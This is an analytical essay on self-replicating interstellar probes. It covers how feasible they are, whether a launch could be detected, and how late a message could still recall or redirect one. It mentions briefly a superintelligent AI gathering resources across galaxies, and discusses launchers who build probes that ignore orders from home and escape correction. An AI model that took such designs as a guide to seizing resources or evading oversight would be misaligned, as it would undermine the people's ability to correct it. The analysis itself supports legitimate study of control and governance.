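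The physicist James Benford thinks the press has been too quick to write off Starshot. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (Centauri Dreams, 2026), he says that Starshot paused in 2024 to restructure and seek wider support, and that its first phase had met its goals by finding credible solutions to the major problems. *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (Benford, 2026) covers the results, which include work on laser arrays and on sending data home across light years. But he says the two main pieces of hardware, the laser array and the craft with its sail, still need extensive development.

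University groups are still working on sails. Penn Engineering's *A New Kind of Light Sail Brings Interstellar Travel One Step Closer* describes a design for a mission like Starshot, in which a craft of about a gram picks up speed over several minutes. A 30-gram seed would be about thirty times as heavy. It would also have to stop at its target, which Starshot planned only to fly past.

Osmanov (2026), in *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes*, considers using pulsars to launch probes, so that nobody would have to build a launcher. A pulsar is a rapidly spinning neutron star, the collapsed core of a dead star, with an extremely strong magnetic field. An electrically charged probe placed in the field has to follow a field line, which turns with the star. The probe slides outwards like a bead on a spinning rod, gaining speed until the magnetic force is too weak to carry it round.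 This acceleration lasts about one rotation. Near the fastest-spinning young pulsars, the smallest probes could reach a Lorentz factor of about 25, or 99.9% of the speed of light. Ordinary pulsars could accelerate them to at least 4% of the speed of light.

The probes in Osmanov's calculation have radii between 10 and 1,000 nanometres. Even the largest would weigh no more than about a hundred-billionth of a gram, three trillion times less than a 30-gram replicator. The smallest are much smaller than any known cell, and Osmanov expects them to manage only simple tasks. He leaves self-replication out of the study and doesn't deal with braking. The nearest known pulsars are hundreds of light years away, so a group would need a working starship before it could use one. Pulsars therefore couldn't help with a first launch from Earth, though they might one day help a civilisation that had already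 spread through part of the galaxy.

### How much of itself a machine can copy

The 30-gram seed in these calculations can make everything it needs. Designs based on existing technology are much heavier and can make only some of what they need. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) examines how much of itself a small spacecraft could copy with current or nearly current methods. The proposed probe has a mass of about 70 kilograms, a body the size of a very large suitcase and 18 square metres of solar panels. A robotic arm scoops up asteroid material. The probe mixes metal powder with an organic binder to make a kind of clay, squeezes the clay into shape layer by layer and heats it until the metal fuses. The arm then assembles the parts.

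Borgue and Hein estimate that the probe could copy roughly 70% of its mass. The other 23 kilograms, including the computers, sensors and solar cells, would have to come from Earth. The share it could copy is probably lower, because they count the mining and printing equipment as fully copied but elsewhere list its wiring and other electrical parts among the parts to bring from Earth. They concluded that complete self-replication was not feasible with the AI and 3D printing of the time.

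Their design was for exploring the solar system, where it would begin to save on launch costs after about 17 copies. It could not work as an interstellar seed because it runs on sunlight and its thrusters can change its speed by at most 160 metres a second, while 0.2c is 60,000 kilometres a second. Something else would have to launch it, and accelerating 70 kilograms to that speed would take as much energy as the world uses in nearly two hours, again without any means of slowing down.

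A machine that can copy 70% of itself is much less than 70% of the way to being a replicator. Marinko (2026) points out in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* that NASA's 1980 study assumed a factory could make 90 to 96% of its own components and would receive the rest from home. The missing few per cent are the hardest parts to make, such as semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and electrical insulation. Marinko, a career metallurgist and process engineer, suspects that shrinking a chip factory to fit inside a probe may be the entire problem.

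One suggestion from Marinko's readers was a factory ship that carries a stock of these parts from star to star, building simpler probes until the stock runs out. In a follow-up, *What the Comments Taught Me*, Marinko (2026) calls this a good idea but says it concedes the point. Marinko divides the stock by the amount each copy needs to get the number of generations. That calculation actually gives the number of copies, so the stock would run out in fewer generations if the copies also make copies. A thousand sets of chips would last for only about ten doublings.

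A seed that has to build a Dyson swarm would run out of the electronics it carried very early in construction. Even if one milligram of electronics could control each square kilometre of collector, a full swarm at Mercury's distance from a Sun-like star would need 42 million tonnes of electronics. The seed could not carry even a tiny fraction of that, so it would have to make its own.

Ellery thinks this is possible and that self-replicating machines are close. He simplifies the problem by treating almost any robot as electric motors and the electronics that control them, and argues that a machine that can print both from local materials can build the rest. His group has printed a prototype electric motor, although it needed some assembly by hand. The group has also deposited molten aluminium directly onto silicone plastic, a step towards printing metal and plastic together, and has made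 hinged panels that a motor unfolds.

For electronics, Ellery proposes going back to vacuum tubes. They need only a few materials, mainly tungsten, nickel, an iron alloy for the wiring, and glass or ceramic. Making them doesn't require the extreme purity and precision of a chip factory. To save space, the tubes would form analogue neural networks instead of ordinary digital circuits. When he made the proposal, his group had not yet printed the tubes. They would also be far bulkier than chips, a drawback for a probe whose launch cost depends on its mass. The seed might carry ordinary chips for its own use and build tubes at its destination, but it would then have to run its industry on much cruder computers than the one it brought.

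### Refining, furnaces and wear

A seed has to turn rock into usable material before it can make motors or electronics, and Marinko's most specific objections concern this step. On Earth, engineers use gravity, water and air to concentrate ore, for example by letting heavy grains sink or making light ones float. An asteroid has almost no gravity, no air and no ready supply of liquid water. Magnets and electric fields might separate the ore instead, but nobody has shown this at industrial scale, and both work badly on the fine, clinging dust that covers asteroids.

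Furnaces are another difficulty, because a furnace needs a heat-resistant lining and making that lining requires a furnace. Marinko knows of no study that has worked through this loop process by process, starting from raw asteroid material.

Readers suggested several solutions. Some asteroids consist largely of metallic nickel and iron, which a probe could melt without first extracting the metal from ore. Magnetic fields could hold the molten metal without a container. A spinning factory would have artificial gravity, and the probe could make insulation from the carbon compounds that are plentiful in some asteroids.

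Marinko accepted part of this. Carbon-rich meteorites are 3 to 5% organic material, so carbon is not scarce, though a probe would still have to concentrate it. Melting nickel-iron without a container would also work, but it would take extra power because the exposed metal loses heat quickly. Getting metal out of an oxide still requires a hot, closed, lined furnace, as does the powder method that Swedish manufacturers use to make iron without melting it. A reader with experience in the chip industry recalled a researcher's estimate that suitable linings would take a decade or two to develop, which Marinko called fair. On that estimate, linings are a research project, and chips remain the harder obstacle.

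Another reader proposed that a probe start with crude tools and use them to make better ones, as people did. A factory that grew by 1% a day would double in 70 days. Marinko answered that people had a whole planet's concentrated ores, water and air to draw on, and that a factory able to copy 99% of itself stops growing when it runs out of the other 1%. He doesn't claim that the gradual approach is impossible. He has begun a paper design for a complete probe, which will list every part the probe cannot make and the mass of each.

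Marinko also doubts that a probe would still work when it arrived. Over long periods, radiation damages materials, metals slowly deform, and tin grows fine whiskers that can short-circuit electronics. The best evidence about how long spacecraft last comes from the two Voyagers, which have been running for about 50 years, though with many instruments switched off. Marinko is considering voyages of tens of thousands of years, but a seed travelling at 0.2c would reach Alpha Centauri in 22 years. Hitting gas and dust at high speed would be a greater danger to it than ageing. Ageing matters far more for the probes sent from there to other galaxies, since even Andromeda, the nearest large one, is 2.5 million light years away.

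The most basic reply to Marinko is that self-replicating systems already cover the Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg rely on the same fact when they base their 30-gram replicator on bacteria and acorns. Marinko answers that cells tolerate mistakes, most offspring die, and natural selection has had billions of years to act on the survivors. A probe would have to build particular things accurately within decades. Designers who gave up those requirements would be seeding a biosphere and could not predict what it would become.

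This argument applies better to evolution than to growth. An acorn becomes an oak in decades, not billions of years, and living cells routinely build complex molecules with very few errors. Engineers might one day reprogram such cells, but the cells would still have to survive on an asteroid and build computers there.

### What better AI changes

Armstrong and Sandberg expected people to have both AI and self-replicating machines within a few thousand years. That estimate already looks far too cautious for AI. By late 2026, AI systems can complete long software projects with little supervision and prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. This matters for Borgue and Hein's conclusion because they regarded immature AI as one of the main limits on self-replication. They kept their probe small partly so that people on Earth could help run it, which would be impossible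 at Alpha Centauri, where sending a question and getting an answer would take almost nine years.

AI may also speed up the design of furnaces, refining methods and simpler electronics, but somebody would still have to build the equipment and run it in low gravity long enough to find out what breaks. Capable AI also makes the chip problem worse in one respect, because the strongest systems run in data centres, on chips that only a few factories in the world can make. A 30-gram seed would have to run its AI on a few grams of hardware, with very little power, and later make more of that hardware out of rock.

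### How large the group would have to be

Estimates of the smallest group that could launch probes differ mainly in what they assume the group already has. In *Capturing the cosmos*, Olson expects someone to launch self-replicating probes late this century, most likely a small, secretive group, perhaps a network of followers inside a few powerful companies. His reasons are mostly political. Any particular plan for the universe would have more opponents than supporters, so a government or other large, open organisation would struggle to agree on one, and opponents could easily sabotage the effort.

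Olson says much less about the engineering. He expects small groups to use technology that others have already developed, and to send so many cheap probes that most can fail. He admits to passing over major breakthroughs, above all self-replicating machines and artificial life, and offers the insects on his car windscreen as evidence that small flying machines can find resources and reproduce. He also describes Starshot as in active development, which it no longer is. His argument gives good reasons why a small group might want to act alone, but doesn't show that it could. The group could buy a ready-made replicator only if self-copying machines were already in ordinary use, probably in asteroid mining, and many other people would then own them too.

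Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh argue in *Outrunning the law* (2015) that any spacefaring group of reasonable size could escape into space and expand through it relatively easily. They assume, as the six-hour calculation does, that people can copy nature and keep expanding their manufacturing, which is most of what Marinko disputes. A spacefaring group also already has industry in space, so their conclusion is weak evidence about what a few hundred people on Earth could do.

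MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse think that settling other star systems could become possible soon after an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. If robots improved as well, they might do decades of work on furnaces and chip-making in a few years. The group's size would then matter much less than how many machines, factories and power stations it controlled, so a dozen people with a vast robotic workforce might be able to launch probes even if a sect of ten thousand without one could not.

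Some writers on space governance doubt that a group with such a workforce should begin with another star. Of two rivals with equally good self-copying machines, one might send a seed to Alpha Centauri while the other builds solar collectors around the Sun. On Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable, the second group would complete its Dyson swarm after 31 years. The seed would have reached Alpha Centauri nine years earlier, but would need another 22 years to finish its own swarm. The group at home could therefore start launching probes on a large scale much sooner. It would also avoid the cost of an interstellar launcher at the outset, and it could repair its machines when they fail.

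The group that controls the Sun's energy might also be able to stop its rival by disabling the rival's launching laser. That would leave the rival with only rockets, which would probably take a century or more to reach Alpha Centauri. But a laser push might last only ten minutes and would be over before anyone outside the launching group could do much about it. A seed that relied on a laser at home to slow it down would be far more vulnerable, because a rival would have some twenty years to seize or block the laser, and the seed would then fly past its target. A seed with its own magnetic sail would not have this weakness.

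The comparison assumes that both groups are free to build around the Sun. A group too weak to hold anything in the solar system, or one that expected others to dismantle its collectors, might still prefer to send a seed. Firing lasers for ten minutes is a much smaller undertaking than building a Dyson swarm. But the group would need hundreds of gigawatts of laser power to launch a 30-gram replicator, and thousands of times more to launch one close to what engineers can now design.

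## Whether a launch could be seen coming or detected afterwards

Most research on spotting unfamiliar space technology comes from astronomers looking for extraterrestrials. They call traces of such technology technosignatures, and *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) reviews the many kinds that researchers have proposed. These astronomers search across light years without knowing where to look. People watching for a launch from the solar system would usually be only light minutes or hours away, so their task would be much easier until the probe left.

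### Building the industry

Nobody could miss a Dyson swarm in the last years of its construction. On Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable, machines would by then be lifting material off Mercury with tens of thousands of times the power the planet receives from sunlight.

The swarm would be less obvious in its early years. Its collectors would start with an area of one square kilometre, but soon after the tenth year they would cover more area than the face of Ceres, the largest asteroid, which Giuseppe Piazzi found with a small telescope in 1801. The swarm would then be about 21 years from completion. If nobody became alarmed until it was 1% complete, only about three and a half years would remain.

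Existing maps of the solar system are too coarse to show a small factory in most places. According to Vidal and colleagues, the best resolution spacecraft have achieved is half a metre on the Moon, enough to show the Apollo landers and the astronauts' tracks, but 250 metres on Mercury. The best in the asteroid belt is about 410 metres, on Ceres. The maps also cannot show anything built after the spacecraft passed.

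Military radars and telescopes track satellites and larger debris close to the Earth, and some of this work now extends towards the Moon. But Vidal and colleagues say we are far from closely monitoring everything that enters or leaves the Earth. Even estimates of how much natural material falls on the planet range from 5 to 300 tonnes a day.

Farther out, astronomers rely mainly on surveys that repeatedly photograph wide areas of sky, such as the Vera Rubin Observatory's in Chile. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) points out that such surveys can track the millions of known small bodies and pick out new or odd ones. They would reveal a change in an asteroid's orbit sooner than they would reveal quiet mining. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, expects traces of asteroid processing by self-replicating machines to be hard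 to tell from natural ones. But he is discussing long-abandoned alien workings, and an active factory would also give off heat.

Instruments could also record a launch without anyone recognising it. In 1967, American satellites built to detect nuclear tests picked up the first known gamma-ray burst, a flash of radiation from deep space. Although the data weren't classified, six years passed before scientists worked out that the flash came from the sky. Outsiders can't properly assess some of the data that military instruments collect. Astronomers still disagree over whether a meteor recorded in 2014 came from another star, partly because the military hasn't published the uncertainties in its measurements.

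### Whether preparations could stay secret

Olson thinks a small group could hide its purpose by recruiting people who can keep quiet and forcing out anyone who wavers. But he also expects several such groups to exist and watch one another closely, which would make secrecy harder. Some writers on space governance think the early stages of a swarm could go unnoticed for a time, because they would look much like any other space industry. One of them gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and thinks that even then it wouldn't work for long.

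Critics reply that the industrial effort would be too large to hide. Most of the necessary technology doesn't exist, and the people working on parts of it are scattered and poorly funded. Bringing their work together would take a research programme larger than Apollo.

The critics are probably right while the technology is new. If self-copying machines were already common in asteroid mining, a group could start with equipment that attracted no attention, but there would also be many more people and instruments in space to notice what it did next. A group sending a single seed would need no swarm, but it would still have to buy lasers costing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars, and suppliers and banks might notice the project before any astronomer did.

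### The launch

Consider the 5-kilogram probe with antimatter brakes, and suppose the launcher brings it to 0.99c at a steady 100,000 times Earth's gravity, as felt on board. With *a* for that acceleration and *γ* about 7.09, the launch takes

*t* = *γv* / *a* ≈ 2,150 seconds, or about 36 minutes,

and the probe covers

*d* = (*γ* − 1)*c*² / *a* ≈ 5.6 × 10¹¹ metres.

That is 3.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The probe gains 2.7 × 10¹⁸ joules, so the average power is about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 67 times the world's rate of energy use.

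Launching a much lighter craft at a lower speed would be far less conspicuous. The 5-kilogram probe has about 1.5 million times the kinetic energy of a one-gram craft at 0.2c. *Searching for technosignatures in exoplanetary systems with current and future missions* (2022) gives a laser power of 100 gigawatts or more for a craft like Starshot's. The table lists the power of the laser light for the two lighter craft, but the power that reaches the probe for the heaviest.

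| What the launcher sends | Speed | Power | Compared with world energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 g flyby craft | 0.2c | 100 gigawatts or more | about 1/190 or more |
| 30 g seed, including its sail | 0.2c | 500 gigawatts | about 1/40 |
| 5 kg probe | 0.99c | 1.3 million gigawatts | 67 times |

The gram-scale craft does not replicate itself, so the 30-gram seed, which a laser pushes for ten minutes, is the least conspicuous launch considered here that could lead to space settlement.

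People in the solar system could detect the 5-kilogram launch from its waste heat. If half the launcher's power were lost as heat, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, it would give off 1.3 × 10¹⁵ watts. A telescope one astronomical unit away would receive about as much energy from this heat as from the light of the Pole Star, though the heat would arrive as infrared and come from along the length of the launcher. An infrared telescope pointed at the launcher would detect it easily.

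People on Earth could still detect a launch late. Light from a launcher four astronomical units away takes 33 minutes to arrive, so they would see the launch begin only two or three minutes before it ended.

A laser beam would be harder to see from the side than a hot launcher. *Novel Technosignatures* (2020) notes that beams for pushing sails would generally be narrow. Astronomers have proposed looking for light that spills past the edge of a sail, but Vidal and colleagues point out that the builders would try to waste as little light as possible, and a beam that fitted the sail perfectly would spill none.

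Astronomers at another star would have little chance of seeing either launch unless they were in the path of the beam. The Sun is about 300 billion times brighter than the waste heat from the 5-kilogram launch. More optimistic estimates of detectability assume large ships with engines. The engineer Robert Zubrin calculated in 1995 that visible light from such ships might be detectable from hundreds of light years away, and their low-frequency radio emissions from thousands. According to *Novel Technosignatures*, the visible-light case involves 120,000 trillion watts, more than 6,000 times the world's energy use.

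### The coasting probe

At 0.99c, the probe would be farther away than Neptune about four hours after launch. The Rubin survey takes several nights to cover its part of the sky, so it would probably not photograph the right place in time. Vidal and colleagues say that spacecraft may be visible only while they speed up, slow down or turn, so a coasting probe may not be visible.

A coasting probe scatters some radiation. Space is full of microwaves left over from the early universe, at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015) calculated that these microwaves would gain energy as they bounced off the front of a very fast craft, like light off an approaching mirror. An observer near the craft's path would see a source that moved against the distant background and grew brighter while its apparent temperature fell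 quickly. Yurtsever and Wilkinson know of no natural source at these wavelengths that behaves this way.

The effect depends strongly on speed and direction. For an observer straight ahead of a craft at 0.99c, the reflected microwaves would have an apparent temperature of about 540 kelvin, the temperature of a hot oven. At 0.64c, the slowest case Yurtsever and Wilkinson plot, the pattern is much less distinct, and the temperature straight ahead would be only about 12 kelvin. Microwaves reflected back towards the launch site would lose energy, so the effect would be hardest to detect from there.

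Yurtsever and Wilkinson suggest that current technology could detect the effect from Earth, but they did not calculate from how far away. Detection seems doubtful because so little power is involved. By their formula for the drag on the craft, a probe with a front of one square centimetre would transfer less than a millionth of a watt to the microwaves, and even a front of 100 square metres would transfer less than a watt. The signal is real, but it would not help anyone find a small probe light years away.

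Radar would do no better. *Electromagnetic Pulse Scattering by a Spacecraft Nearing Light Speed* (2017) finds that radar echoes could in principle reveal the speed of such a craft. But a pulse sent one hour after the probe left would take 99 hours to catch up with it. The echo would return about eight days after launch, from more than 700 astronomical units away. Radar echoes fade with the fourth power of distance, so this one would be too faint to detect.

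### The settlement at the far end

A probe fires its engine again when it brakes. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) explains that an engine's glow may look brighter to observers if the ship is approaching them at close to the speed of light. The people who watched it leave would see a dimmer glow, receiving about 40,000 times less light at the start of braking from 0.99c than if the same engine were at rest. The gamma rays from an antimatter engine wouldn't help much either, since *Limits from CGRO/EGRET Data on the Use of Antimatter* finds them detectable across space only from an undertaking "truly immense by human standards".

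Magnetic sails may be easier to detect, because they give off radio waves as they push against the gas between the stars. Zubrin's longest detection ranges are for these emissions, but he was considering large ships. The waves would have frequencies of a few tens of kilohertz, which the Earth's upper atmosphere blocks, so the receivers would have to be in space.

Industry would be much more visible than braking. A Dyson swarm turns starlight into waste heat, which is brightest in the infrared. Ellery puts its temperature at 200 to 400 kelvin. Searches around other stars show that this heat can be ambiguous. In 2024, a project called Hephaistos picked seven candidates from about five million stars. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) reports an estimate that dusty galaxies lie behind stars by chance often enough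 to explain all seven. *Project Hephaistos* (2026) also reports evidence that, for most of the candidates, the position of the light source shifts, as it would if some of the light came from another object. Searches for galaxies full of swarms have found no promising candidates.

Alpha Centauri would be an easier case because it is close and astronomers already know what it normally looks like, but the evidence would come late. A seed travelling at 0.2c would take 22 years to get there, and light from its arrival would take another 4.4 years to come back. If the swarm grew on Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable, people on Earth would see it reach 1% of its full size about 54 years after the launch. By then the swarm would have been complete for about a year, and the first probes might have left for other galaxies.

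*On the interstellar Von Neumann micro self-reproducing probes* (Osmanov, 2019) models replicators that feed on gas instead of settling on planets and asteroids. These microscopic machines fly through a cloud of hydrogen and copy themselves every few years. The protons they sweep up give off radiation as they accelerate. The swarm would glow mainly in the infrared, brightening by a factor of about 2.7 every nine years if the machines travel at 0.01c, or every 11 months at 0.1c. Osmanov thinks telescopes might see the swarm, which could emit up to 10¹³ watts. But that is only about half the power humanity uses, and the Orion Nebula, one of the nearest large clouds of this kind, is about 1,300 light years away.

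In *On a spectral pattern of the Von-Neumann probes*, Osmanov (2020) corrects some of the earlier figures and considers larger machines, about a tenth of a millimetre in radius. Their light would have evenly spaced dips in its spectrum, an unusual pattern that would help astronomers identify them. This swarm would be far brighter, but only because Osmanov chooses the machines' size so that their total output reaches the Sun's.

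The calculation also lets the machines keep doubling after they have used up the cloud's gas. It ends with about 10⁵⁰ machines, which at the size and density Osmanov assumes would have more than ten million times the mass of the cloud they were made from. Osmanov and Berezhiani (2021), in *Prospects of SETI by small size optical telescopes*, use the same growth rule to estimate that a half-metre telescope could see such a swarm from up to 60 parsecs (about 200 light years) away. These detection ranges are therefore unreliable, though the dips may still be worth looking for.

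For other galaxies, the delay is far longer than any proposed period of reflection. Olson points out that people at home could not expect a picture from the nearest large galaxy for at least five million years. If the probes are fast, signals from seven out of eight of the galaxies they eventually reach will never get back to the Milky Way because space is expanding, so people here could never see what the probes had built there.

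### What a warning is worth

Others would have years to inspect, bargain or intervene only during the construction stage, whatever their legal right to do so. They would also have to agree on what they were seeing while it still looked like ordinary industry. By the time the evidence was beyond dispute, the builders of a swarm might control more energy than everyone else combined.

A government that detected a launch in progress would have minutes at most to respond. It could act in that time only if it had a weapon in range of the launcher and had decided in advance under what conditions to fire. Even then, it would risk destroying a launcher that was sending cargo to Mars rather than probes.

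Tracking the launch would still reveal the probe's speed and direction, and so its likely destination. A radio message sent when a probe left at 0.99c would reach Alpha Centauri 16 days before the probe. If the probe travelled at 0.2c, the message would arrive more than 17 years before it. The warning would be useful only if someone living there, or machines already there, could act on it.

Observers might also be able to identify the launchers, who would probably still be in the solar system, where others could punish them. The near-certainty of being identified might deter a company or state with a lot to lose. A sect that had already accepted the punishment would be much harder to deter.

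## Whether a probe can be called back or given new instructions

Olson's warning to would-be launchers that it is no use changing their minds after launch is largely true of a probe's course, but may not be true of what the probe does on arrival. Light travels faster than any probe, so a message sent long after the launch can still reach the destination first. It will change the outcome only if the builders designed the probe to obey it.

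### Bringing the probe home

To come back, a probe would have to stop, accelerate towards home, and then stop again. For Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter probe, returning at 0.99c would raise the starting mass from 3.2 kilograms to about 36 tonnes, because speeding up for the return and stopping at the end each multiply it by about 107. Returning at 0.1c would require a starting mass of only about 4.5 kilograms, but a probe that had gone 100 light years would take 1,000 years to get back. A probe with only a magnetic sail could not turn round in the near-vacuum between galaxies.

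There is little reason to bring the probe home, because an order never to switch on the replicator would do as well and use no fuel. Either order works only if the probe receives it and carries it out. If the probe does not carry out the order, the only physical remedy is to send something faster to destroy or replace it.

### How late a message can leave

Suppose a signal leaves home a time *d* after the probe. When the probe has been travelling for a time *t*, it has covered a distance *vt* and the signal has covered *c*(*t* − *d*). The signal catches the probe when these are equal, which gives

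*t* = *d* / (1 − *v*/*c*).

If people at home take 50 years to decide, their signal reaches a probe moving at 0.5c a century after launch. A probe moving at 0.99c would be 4,950 light years away when the signal reached it, 5,000 years after launch.

Five thousand years seems a discouragingly long time, but it doesn't matter where the signal catches the probe as long as this happens before the probe arrives. The probe reaches a destination at distance *L* after a time *L*/*v*, and the signal gets there at *d* + *L*/*c*. The signal arrives first if

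*d* < *L*/*v* − *L*/*c*.

*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) derives the same condition for a fast ship overtaking a slow one. Here light takes the place of the fast ship. The table shows the latest time after launch that a message could leave. It ignores the expansion of space, which makes little difference at these distances.

| Destination | Distance (light years) | Probe at 0.5c | Probe at 0.8c | Probe at 0.99c |
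|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Centauri | 4.4 | 4.4 years | 13 months | 16 days |
| Centre of the Milky Way | 26,000 | 26,000 years | 6,500 years | 260 years |
| Andromeda | 2.5 million | 2.5 million years | 625,000 years | 25,000 years |
| Perseus–Pisces supercluster | 230 million | 230 million years | 58 million years | 2.3 million years |

A launch towards other galaxies therefore leaves far more time to reconsider than a launch towards nearby stars. If humanity deliberated for 500 years after launching a probe at 0.99c, a message with its conclusion would overtake the probe 49,500 light years away. That would be too late for most of the Milky Way but early enough for every other large galaxy. Humanity could deliberate for about five times as long as writing has existed and still get a message to Andromeda before the probe arrived.

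A group that sent a seed to Alpha Centauri first would leave others less time to stop it. On the timetable worked out earlier, the seed's industry starts launching probes to other galaxies 53 years after the seed leaves Earth. A message to prevent this would have to leave within about 48 years. After that, people at home could still try to reach those probes, but would have many targets instead of one.

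### Whether the message would be received

Designers of real interstellar probes have not planned to send them new instructions late in the mission. Lubin, Messerschmitt and Morrison (2018), in *Interstellar Mission Communications Low Background Regime*, consider a wafer-sized craft flying past Proxima Centauri at 0.2c. They expect to send it instructions only briefly, while it is fairly close to Earth, to correct its course and set its transmitter's wavelength. It would have very little power for anything more. Its laser would send data home at an average of 10 milliwatts, and it could draw useful solar power from the target star for only about an hour.

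The sender at home has no such limits. If no dust got in the way, a 100-gigawatt infrared laser with optics a kilometre wide would deliver about seven photons a second to a 100-square-centimetre lens in Andromeda, by the formula that Lubin and colleagues use for received light. A slow message could get through at that rate.

Aiming the beam would be much harder. At Andromeda it would be only about 160 astronomical units (AU) wide, where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so the sender would have to know which star the replicator had settled at and where that star would be 2.5 million years later. Hitting a probe in flight would be harder still. After 5,000 years at 0.99c, the same beam would be about a third of an AU wide, and the probe would receive it at 14 times its original wavelength.

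It would be easier to send the message to the whole destination galaxy and let the replicator build a large receiver, like the radio telescope array in MacAskill's Forethought essay. Spreading the laser beam over all of Andromeda would weaken it by a factor of more than a thousand trillion. To collect one photon a second, the replicator would need a receiver of about 5 million square kilometres, roughly a ten-billionth of the area of a full Dyson swarm. Picking the signal out from background light would take a larger receiver, though a more powerful transmitter would reduce the area needed.

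The sender would have to keep repeating the message, because any signal that arrived before the replicator had built a receiver would be lost. Building the receiver would require some industry, so the replicator would have to start building industry before it could receive a message permitting or forbidding it.

### Where messages stop getting through

For distant galaxies, expansion limits how many messages can ever pass between a settlement and home. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the 16.6 billion light years that light can still cover as a budget. The probe's flight uses up as much of the budget as light could have covered in the same time. Each signal between the settlement and home then uses up the distance between them. If the settlement sends the first signal, the greatest distance at which *n* signals can pass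 back and forth is

*R*ₙ = *vR*ₘₐₓ / (1 + *nv*),

where *v* is the speed of expansion as a fraction of *c* and *R*ₘₐₓ is the whole budget. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, a fraction 1/(1 + *nv*)³ of all the galaxies that the probes ever reach lies within that range.

If probes travel at almost the speed of light, only one in eight of the galaxies they settle can ever send a message home, and only one in 27 can send a message and receive an answer. Slower probes reach fewer galaxies, but a larger share of those galaxies can communicate with home. At 0.5c, about 30% can send a message home and an eighth can get a reply. At 0.26c, half can send a message home.

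Messages from home can reach far more settlements, because they can set out before a probe arrives. Under the same assumptions, if probes move steadily at 0.99c, people at home could wait nearly 170 million years to send a signal and it would still arrive before the probes at the farthest galaxies they will ever reach. People at home could therefore send new orders to every settlement the probes will ever found, but would never learn whether most of them obeyed. Only the nearest one in 27 could report a problem and receive advice about it, so orders for the rest would have to be written without being able to observe the conditions there.

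The expansion of the universe does not limit contact within the Local Group, and beyond it, nearer galaxies can exchange many more signals with us than distant ones. NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the group, could exchange about 2,770 signals with the Milky Way, counting each direction separately. The Perseus–Pisces supercluster could exchange about 70. Ord expects neighbouring groups of galaxies to lose contact permanently in about 150 billion years, and argues that a civilisation would have to start its outposts in a good direction before then.

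### What the builders could allow

The simplest probe carries fixed orders. Nobody can hijack it, and nobody can correct it either, including the people who launched it.

The orders could instead expire. A replicator might copy itself for a thousand years and then stop unless it had received a renewal. Control would still be slow. If people at home stopped sending renewals to Andromeda today, the last one would arrive in 2.5 million years, and copying would continue for another thousand years. But the project would eventually end without further signals. That is reassuring if people at home have changed their minds, but it would be disastrous if a war had destroyed the transmitter and the settlements were all that was left of humanity. Renewals also could not continue forever. The last signal that can reach a galaxy now 8 billion light years away will leave home in about 12 billion years,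 so by then people at home would have to make the orders permanent or let the settlement shut down.

A probe could also land, build a receiver and wait. If it waits for a time *W* before doing anything irreversible, the deadline for a message becomes

*d* < *L*/*v* − *L*/*c* + *W*.

Having a probe wait before it replicates makes the most difference for nearby targets. A message to a probe sent to Alpha Centauri at 0.2c normally has to leave less than 18 years after launch to arrive before the probe lands. If the probe waited 500 years after landing, the message could leave up to 517 years after launch. For a probe sent to Andromeda at 0.99c, the same wait would extend the deadline by only 2%. But a waiting probe has to stay in working order, and it might lose the star system to a rival that starts replicating sooner.

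The builders must also decide what a probe does if it waits the full time and hears nothing. The probe cannot easily tell whether humanity is still deliberating, humanity no longer exists, or somebody is jamming the signal. Whether the probe is set to go ahead after a long silence or to stay dormant, anyone who wants that outcome can bring it about by blocking the messages.

The most flexible design accepts new orders at any time, provided they are genuine. Reprogramming distant probes is an old idea, and the online encyclopaedia daviddarling.info gives an engineering reason for it. People at home will keep inventing things and could send plans for better engines. Even a group with no doubts about its values might want such upgrades. It could design its probes to accept new engines but refuse new purposes, although someone else might be able to hide a change of purpose in the plans for a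 very capable machine.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* argues that every probe should carry its own enforcer, because help from the next galaxy would come too late. This deals with the delay, but the enforcer would be applying rules written before the launch. If humanity was still deliberating when the probes left, the enforcer would need a way to receive the result.

### Why the launchers might refuse

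A group that wanted to lock in a particular future would have good reason to build probes that can't receive new instructions. Olson expects the launchers to be secretive and dogmatic. Such people would worry that whoever is in charge at home a thousand years later, very possibly their opponents, could take control of a probe that accepts revisions.

Launchers who wanted to prevent anyone from recalling or redirecting their probe would have to design it to ignore signals from home. They could not keep it from receiving those signals for long, because a replicator that sends copies to other stars will probably need telescopes to choose its targets, and those could pick up a strong signal. Outsiders could discover this design only by examining the probe before it left, and a secretive group would not let them.

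Some early launchers would want to keep a channel open to their probes. Olson discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligent AI that cares only about what happens on its home planet but gathers resources from other galaxies to help protect it. The AI would have to stay in touch with its distant machines, because they would be useless unless they could send something back. It would gain nothing from galaxies too far away to signal home. A group that launched early only to secure territory, intending to let humanity decide later how to use it, would also want a channel. The groups most likely to omit one are those that care about what the distant settlements become.

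### Who may send instructions

If the probes accept orders, control over millions of galaxies depends on who holds the code that proves an order is genuine. Public-key signatures would be the natural method. The sender signs each message with a secret key, and every probe carries a matching public key that can check signatures but cannot create them. An impostor without the secret key could not give a probe orders, even with a more powerful transmitter in the same galaxy.

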